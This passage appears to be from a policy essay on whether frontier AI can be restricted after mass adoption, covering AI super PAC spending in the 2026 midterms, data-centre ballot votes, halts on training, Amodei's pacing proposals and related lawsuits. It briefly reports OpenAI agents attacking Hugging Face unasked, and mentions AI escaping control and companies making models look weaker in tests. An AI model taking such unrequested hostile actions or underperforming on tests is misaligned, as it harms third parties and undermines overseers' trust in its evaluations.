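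Even if revenue has grown a good deal since July, most of that price must reflect profits that investors expect from future models, so the shareholders are mainly prospective beneficiaries. But if a government announced a strict limit on those models, the share price would fall at once and they would lose money. A stock market turns an expected gain into wealth that people already own and can lose. The couples who hoped to clone a child had no such wealth, and the seed companies had only patents of doubtful value. The distinction between premise 2's two groups therefore matters much less for AI than it did for the earlier technologies, and investors have a reason to fight limits on models that nobody has trained.

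### Two networks of political money

In American elections, companies and rich donors can act through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on a race provided they don't coordinate with the candidate. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two main AI networks. One of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and wants light regulation, with a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Uber and Lyft used the same tactic when they asked state legislatures to override city bans. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a venture capital firm, gave the network $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors.

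The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its support from Anthropic. In February 2026 the company announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, WYSU (2026) reported, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million of his own. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections.

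It is unclear how much money Leading the Future has. The network said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed counts $75.1 million for the network's four committees over the whole election cycle. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

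The networks' biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, finished second. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's total from federal filings is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of the two networks' primary spending.

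The industry's opponents of regulation gained little from his defeat, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a commentator who noticed that Leading the Future had not celebrated. He thought the network knew it hadn't caused the result. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival, and its candidate still lost.

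### What the money bought in November

Much of the reporting on the November midterms combined AI money with money from cryptocurrency companies, which run similar super PACs. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calculates that twelve competitive races had been decided by the next morning, and that these committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side in nine of them. But about $64 million of that was crypto money spent on one race, the Ohio Senate contest that Sherrod Brown won. AI committees of every kind spent about $7 million in those nine races. Over the whole campaign, the crypto industry spent $170 million, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, while Stan gives $79 million for AI across 68 seats.

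The table shows contested races in which the AI committees had a clear position on regulation. Crypto money is left out.

| Race | Spending by opponents of strict regulation | Spending by supporters of regulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Graham | None listed | Graham lost |
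| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Buckhout in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th district | None listed | $600,000 against Evans, $977,000 for Rutinel in his primary | Rutinel beat Evans |
| Alabama 2nd district | None listed | $960,000 for Marques in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $263,000 for Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

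Another group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, supported Republicans in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost. Its Kansas advertisement promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit".

Supporters of regulation have the better record in this table, but six races are far too few to show that voters rewarded their position. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and most Republicans in the closest races lost, whichever AI network had backed them. Party probably mattered more than AI money in most of these races.

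South Carolina is the most likely exception. Darline Graham, a Republican, took over her late brother's Senate seat in July and said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers". The industry's financial support for Graham became part of the case against her. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a strongly Republican state.

Leading the Future seems to have become cautious after the spring. Sledge calculates that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

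White explains that crypto committees give money to near-certain winners to buy or reward loyalty. If Leading the Future had the same purpose in safe seats, the benefit will come when Congress votes on AI bills. The November results are good evidence that AI money can't easily persuade voters, but much weaker evidence about its influence on legislators.

AI companies and their investors clearly have a stake in frontier AI, but they don't agree on what to protect. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted $29 million of direct spending by pro-AI groups and $21 million by AI-sceptic groups shortly before the midterms. Not everyone who gains from AI opposes restricting it, since Anthropic's money supports restriction.

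### Researchers and governments

AI researchers depend on AI for their own work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or more than half a million dollars over a working year. Among assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% without help, up from 23% in March. These are OpenAI's own measurements of a product it sells. If a government stopped frontier development, OpenAI's researchers would lose both a tool and the subject of their research, while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes would hardly notice.

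There is less evidence on whether researchers would resist a ban. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 American adults. It asked about AI systems able to feel and perceive, which neither group thought likely to exist yet. Among the researchers, 66% disagreed with government bans on such systems, compared with 41% of the public. But 78% of the researchers also rejected the idea that governments should never regulate them. The survey is old for this field and its subject is unusual, so it is only weak evidence that researchers would resist a ban more than regulation.

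Governments can be beneficiaries too. Rouhandeh writes that the Trump administration has bet its economic programme on the AI industry, which ties Republicans in Congress to the industry's success. The White House has also acted on this interest. According to Axios, it pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia made AI money an issue in his state Senate campaign and won.

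Public opinion may give the two leading AI powers another reason to avoid shared limits. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, Chinese respondents preferred national rules for AI to international ones, Americans had no clear preference, and respondents in the other five countries preferred international rules.

### Data centres and their neighbours

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, buildings full of computers that need land and a great deal of electricity. Many people who live nearby fear that the centres will raise their bills and change their neighbourhood, so they defend existing practice much as seed savers did.

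In November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures that would restrict data centres in some way, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres lost 40 of the votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Voters worried about energy bills, land use and local control, according to Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026). Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) adds anger over pollution and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting this battle for years.

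These residents acted together, as AI's users have not, and Olson's reasoning helps to explain why. A town is a small group, each household could see what it stood to lose, and taking part required only a vote. The total still exaggerates national opposition, because such measures are most likely in places where opponents have already organised. National polls show a smaller but substantial majority. Rouhandeh cites a Gallup finding that seven in ten Americans oppose data centres in their area.

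Democratic candidates up and down the ticket in Texas also campaigned on data centres, according to Ruddock's (2026) opinion article *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. The state exempts the centres from sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, and James Talarico, who won the Senate seat, wants to end the exemption. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed the state giving billions to data centres while it closed their schools.

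Opposing a nearby data centre is different from opposing frontier AI. About half of American adults use chatbots, so many of the people who voted against data centres must use them, and they can keep doing so wherever the computers are. A company that one town refuses can try another. But if enough towns refuse, companies will find it harder to train larger models, even if the voters didn't intend that. These residents could become allies for people who want to slow AI for other reasons, as seed savers were for campaigners against genetic engineering.

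Companies may be able to win some of them over. In the Washington AI Network's poll, adults opposed a local data centre by 47% to 34%, but supported one by 50% to 24% when Morning Consult offered a package that included lower electricity bills, 500 local jobs, money for schools and limits on water use. Several of the Network's sponsors build data centres or sell them power, so they have an interest in this result. No single benefit was enough to overcome the opposition. The question also presented the whole package as certain, while residents deciding on a real project would have to judge whether the company would deliver it.

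## Restricting frontier AI after mass adoption

Premise 4 includes everyone who gains from AI, but a restriction hurts only those who would lose something under it. A government could order companies to withdraw the models people use now, or it could halt the training of more capable models while letting companies keep selling the current ones. These two restrictions would face very different opposition.

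### Withdrawing models or halting training

| Who | Loses under a withdrawal | Loses at once under a halt | Loses later under a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | A handy tool | Nothing | Improvements |
| People whose jobs require AI | Part of how they work | Nothing | Further savings of time |
| AI companies | Almost all their income from AI | Much of their market value | Their lead, as rivals catch up |
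| Shareholders and lenders | Most of their money | Profits they expected from future models | Little more |
| AI researchers | Their main tool | Their current projects | Career prospects |
| Patients | Help from current models | Nothing | Treatments that better models might have found |
| Governments | Tools their agencies use | Nothing | Power, if a rival state carries on |

Suppose a user values today's chatbot at $300 a year, and each year's new models would add another $100. In the first year, a withdrawal costs this user $300 and a halt costs nothing. Both losses then grow by $100 a year. Over ten years the withdrawal costs $7,500 and the halt $4,500, or 60% as much. But the user never sees the improvements that a halt prevents, and probably won't campaign for them. Similarly, the voters in Fernandez and Rodrik's model who reject a reform never find out that they would have gained from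 it.

For users, a halt is close to an anticipatory restriction, so the bans on cloning and sterile seeds are a fair guide to how little they would resist it. The bans are a poor guide to how much companies and shareholders would resist, since both would lose a great deal at once. The argument's conclusion is therefore strong against a withdrawal but only half right about a halt.

### The case for aiming at future systems

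The best-known proposal to restrict only future AI is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition that the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released in October 2025. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports its development and scientists broadly agree that companies can do it safely. They do not object to AI tools, and the institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, suggests that tools could help to solve the world's most pressing problems.

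People could therefore sign without giving up their chatbots, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The Future of Life Institute also lists as signatories the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, President Obama's former adviser Susan Rice, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the call was for a global ban, whereas campaigners in 2023 had asked only for a temporary pause. Like the recommendation on sterile seeds, the call sets conditions for lifting the ban instead of a date.

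A halt that spares today's models has hundreds of millions fewer possible opponents, and it still covers the systems that frighten people most. It is also fairly easy to reverse, whereas a system that has escaped human control may be impossible to recall. Collingridge recommended choosing reversible decisions for this reason. Delay makes a halt harder to impose, because people come to depend on each new model after its release. Each generation of AI has an early stage before anyone uses it, but that stage may last only a few months.

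Legislators would still have to decide which systems to ban. The petition defines them by what a finished system can do, which an inspector can't test until a company has trained it. Cloning posed a similar problem because the same technique could be used for medical research or, in principle, to produce a baby. AI companies use much the same training methods for a slightly better assistant and for a dangerous system, so a ban on the methods would stop both, while a ban on the dangerous system alone would let companies get very close to building it.

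Exempting today's models creates another problem, which had no parallel in cloning or seeds. Companies already use their models to help build better ones, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. If a halt left current models in unrestricted use, companies could keep using them to prepare the next generation.

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a legal waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. He suggested 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, describes the other rules Amodei wants. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training, and companies could not train or deploy more capable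 models without matching progress on safety. But Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His plan would slow development, which is much weaker than the ban the petition's signatories want.

### What a halt would take away

Investors would lose money on the day a government announced a credible halt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market while it prepared to sell shares. If future models account for $1 trillion of a company's value, a permanent halt would destroy most of it. All the AI committees together spent $79 million on the midterms, less than a hundredth of one percent of $1 trillion. By Olson's reasoning, a single company would have ample reason to pay for a much larger campaign. Companies that borrow to build data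 centres would also have to repay their lenders out of smaller profits than planned.

The hardest objection to answer is that shareholders would lobby against a halt. There are good reasons not to feel sorry for them. They knew the risk when they bought, since Anthropic sold its shares in November, two months after its chief executive had called for a slowdown and a week after nonprofits had sued to stop new models. A halt also would not make data centres worthless, because they run existing models too.

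Users may also have come to expect upgrades. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years ago AI struggled to write one sensible line of code, and that it now produces most of the code the leading AI companies use. People who have watched this may regard the next model as already promised and feel a halt as a loss, much as the mug owners felt the loss of a mug. There is little sign of this so far. The protesters who wanted GPT-4o back were defending an old model against a new one, and far more Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast than too slowly.

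Patients have the strongest moral claim of any potential beneficiary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Patients can also be politically powerful. In the dispute over research cloning, charities and families helped defeat a ban even though no treatment existed.

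One reply is that a delay could save more lives than it costs. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that better AI could prevent half of those deaths. Then a one-year delay costs 30 million lives. It is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive by more than

30 million / 8 billion = 0.375 percentage points.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. If the risk were human extinction, that reduction would easily meet this standard. But the calculation treats all lives alike. A patient with a year to live gains little from a safer world in 2035 and could reasonably object to the delay.

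Scientists could also keep using current models during a halt, and a law could exempt specialised systems that do only medical research. Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, summarises Amodei's view that approval may become the bottleneck in medicine, because new drugs must still get through trials, regulators and insurers. If so, faster review could make up for some of the time patients lose to slower AI progress. This reply is weaker if the cures depend on a general model far more capable than today's, as Amodei seems to expect.

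### Winning over the losers

Elsewhere, governments overcame incumbents with substitutes, larger bargains, compensation and phase-outs. These are what each could mean for a halt.

| Condition | AI companies | Users | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Sales of existing models and specialised tools | Today's models | Existing models for defence and administration |
| Larger bargain | One set of national rules, or permission to coordinate | None needed | A treaty that also binds rivals |
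| Compensation | Affordable for unfinished data centres, but not for lost market value | Little needed | Access to AI for countries without leading companies |
| Phase-out | Short waiting periods that grow longer | Notice before an old model disappears | Limits that tighten as inspection improves |

For users, the substitute is the model they already have. Grandfathering would let them keep it, as refrigerator owners kept their old ones under the Montreal Protocol. It is harder to apply to AI because companies keep changing their products. Engineers can make a model more useful by adding tools, giving it more computing time or training it a little further, so a law would have to define how much change turns an exempt model into a new one. If the exemption depended on a date, companies would rush to finish their largest models before it, and if it depended on measured ability, they would have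 a reason to make models look weaker in tests. Companies could still retire exempt models, as OpenAI retired GPT-4o, unless the law required them to keep the service going.

Companies would get a much worse substitute than users would. DuPont had something new to sell when it gave up CFCs, whereas a halt on training would leave AI companies with only their old products, which might not stay profitable for long. According to Parekh's account of Amodei's essay, the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Under a fixed limit, the others would soon catch up with the leader, and customers could choose the cheapest of several similar models. In the earlier formula, the share *r* of income that a substitute replaces would start fairly high and then fall.

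In a larger bargain, Congress could also offer companies a national law that overrides the states, which Leading the Future's donors want, in return for binding limits on training. Amodei opposes the trade and wants states to remain free to go further than federal law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him about frontier AI, but would let federal law override the states on ordinary matters such as content labelling. Even this smaller offer might interest companies, and the new Democratic Congress could make it in 2027, but the president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

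No government would pay an AI company $1 trillion for a complete halt, and voters would hardly approve of paying some of the world's richest people not to build something dangerous. Governments could afford to help towns with half-built data centres, or workers who lose their jobs. The Montreal Protocol's fund covered only the extra cost of switching to new chemicals, which was small compared with the value of the industry. AI companies have no equally cheap alternative that would earn them the same profits.

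A phase-out is risky for AI. Announcing a ban on CFCs ten years ahead gave DuPont time to develop better chemicals. Announcing a ban on superintelligence ten years ahead would give companies ten years in which to build it. Amodei's waiting period reverses the usual order by slowing companies a little at first and leaving an agency free to slow them more. If a 90-day wait put back all of the $1 trillion in expected profits by 90 days, at an interest rate of 10%, the company would lose

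$1 trillion × (1 − 1.1^(−90/365)) ≈ $23 billion.

That is about 2% of what a permanent halt would cost, though repeated waits would add to it. It is still far more than a lobbying campaign would cost, so Olson's condition implies that companies should fight even a single wait. But the calculation leaves out the chance that an AI disaster would ruin the company. A shareholder who thought the wait would reduce the chance of losing the whole $1 trillion by three percentage points should welcome it.

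### Companies that ask for limits

Some AI companies asked for limits in 2026. In June, days after filing confidentially to sell its shares, Anthropic suggested that a slowdown might benefit the world if its competitors agreed to it and someone could enforce it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion at the time. On 12 September Amodei published the first of his two essays. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, agreed with him the same day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that train most models, did not agree.

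Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of progress. AI was increasingly helping to build AI, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposed first putting outside evaluators in companies, then agreeing on limits among democratic countries, and finally seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. He said this did not mean halting model training.

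Critics suspected that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said the plan would "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". According to the subtitle of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". A month earlier, the investor David Sacks had accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026) answered in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Karpf thinks Amodei is right that commercial competition is dangerous, but doesn't trust the company winning the race to decide its pace.

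Whether limits protect a leading company depends on how lawmakers write them. A rich company can afford compulsory testing and resident evaluators more easily than a new one can. Blocking sales of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic also wants, hinders some of its competitors. But a waiting period slows whichever company has the best model and gives the others time to catch up. Parekh says that Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small start-ups would escape them until they became serious rivals. Some of Anthropic's proposals would therefore protect it and others would hurt it, and the evidence doesn't show which effect mattered more to the company.

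Anthropic has also slowed its own AI development a little. On 30 November it announced that it would wait 14 days after finishing training a new frontier model before using it for research on improving future models. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so the company can end them when it likes. Its shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. That suggests investors did not fear a short delay, but one morning's prices are weak evidence, especially as the new shares had been trading erratically.

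Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, considers the 14 days almost worthless. If six more generations of models lead to a system that nobody can control, he calculates, the company will have delayed it by 6 × 14 = 84 days. With the 90-day legal wait, the delay would be 540 days, or about a year and a half. Anthropic won't wait that long alone because its competitors would overtake it. In July, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement that complained of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort. A slower race would be a public good for the companies, in Olson's sense, because all of them might prefer it but each would lose by slowing down alone.

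The companies could solve this problem by agreeing among themselves, but American competition law may forbid it. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the chief executives' public statements amounted to an agreement to slow down, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

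The plaintiffs are existing users, but they don't object if a company slows down by itself or if Congress regulates the whole industry. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety. The case is therefore weak evidence that users would resist a legal halt to defend their claim to future models. It matters more as an obstacle to voluntary agreements between companies to slow down. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, but Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption from competition law.

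President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and wondered why companies would ask for rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". On 29 September his administration and six companies signed an agreement on what the White House calls super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, with commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the terms were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Companies that had asked for binding limits on everyone instead got a promise from each company to supervise itself, which does nothing to relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals.

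### A suit to stop new models

On 12 November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Congress had not imposed such a freeze. The nonprofits are suing under California's unfair competition law. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems, and that the threat has forced the nonprofits to divert money from other work. The practices they consider unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

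The complaint, which accuses the companies of illegally refusing to stop, quotes their executives' warnings. Amodei, for example, said in 2025 that AI's future had a one in four chance of going "really, really badly". A company that asks for limits on safety grounds thus gives its opponents evidence to use in court. Four of the five companies also face the subscribers' suit, which accuses them of illegally agreeing to slow down.

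Courts are a sensible place to challenge an industry with many users, since judges ruled against Napster and TikTok despite their popularity. But those judges applied copyright law to Napster and an act of Congress to TikTok. In this case a judge would have to decide that building more capable AI is an unfair business practice, and then supervise some of the largest companies in the world. An order that broad seems unlikely. Even if the nonprofits won one, the companies could appeal, move training out of California or ask lawmakers to overturn it, and investors with trillions of dollars at stake would help them.

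A narrower victory, such as an order against one dangerous practice, is easier to imagine. The plaintiffs could also gain without winning if the case forced companies to disclose what they know about their models' risks. Either way, users would keep their chatbots and have little reason to take the companies' side.

### Visible harms and rival states

Mass adoption may also make AI easier to restrict. Collingridge reasoned that people can't see the need for control until a technology is in use, and AI's problems are easier to see when several hundred million people use it regularly. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The attack on Hugging Face helped change his mind. Berkowitz reports that the safety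 debate reached a much wider audience in September 2026, after an Anthropic employee resigned publicly and warned of possible doom. Americans also grew angrier about AI while more of them were using it.

However, people usually ask for a remedy that fits the harm they have seen. Someone who has lost work to AI may want help finding a job, and a company attacked by an AI agent may want better security tests. Neither necessarily wants to halt training. Nobody has experienced the worst predicted harm, a system that humans can't control. Visible accidents therefore probably help the case for regulation in general much more than the case for a halt.

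Rivalry between states could prevent a halt even if every user and shareholder accepted one, much as the ban on gas shells collapsed in the First World War before anyone had profited from the shells. The Trump administration wants American companies to stay ahead of China, and Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If this rivalry is the main obstacle, the number of chatbot users is very weak evidence about whether a halt is possible, because governments would have faced much the same temptation to keep developing AI if ChatGPT had never reached the public.

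Competition with China is a weaker argument against a short delay than against a long one. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese companies didn't wait, one 90-day pause would use up a quarter to a half of that lead, and less in practice because American researchers could keep working without the newest model. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to slow China down. But several pauses in a row could use up the whole lead, so a longer halt would need China's agreement.

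Romania's soya ban held because the European Union had something Romania wanted more than soya. The most obvious thing the United States could offer China is advanced chips, but Amodei wants to keep those restricted while the two governments negotiate. China's main reason to agree would then be its own fear of losing control of AI, along with the prospect that American companies would stop too. The two governments have begun to talk, and Amodei welcomed steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could give each side some early practice in trusting the other's reports.
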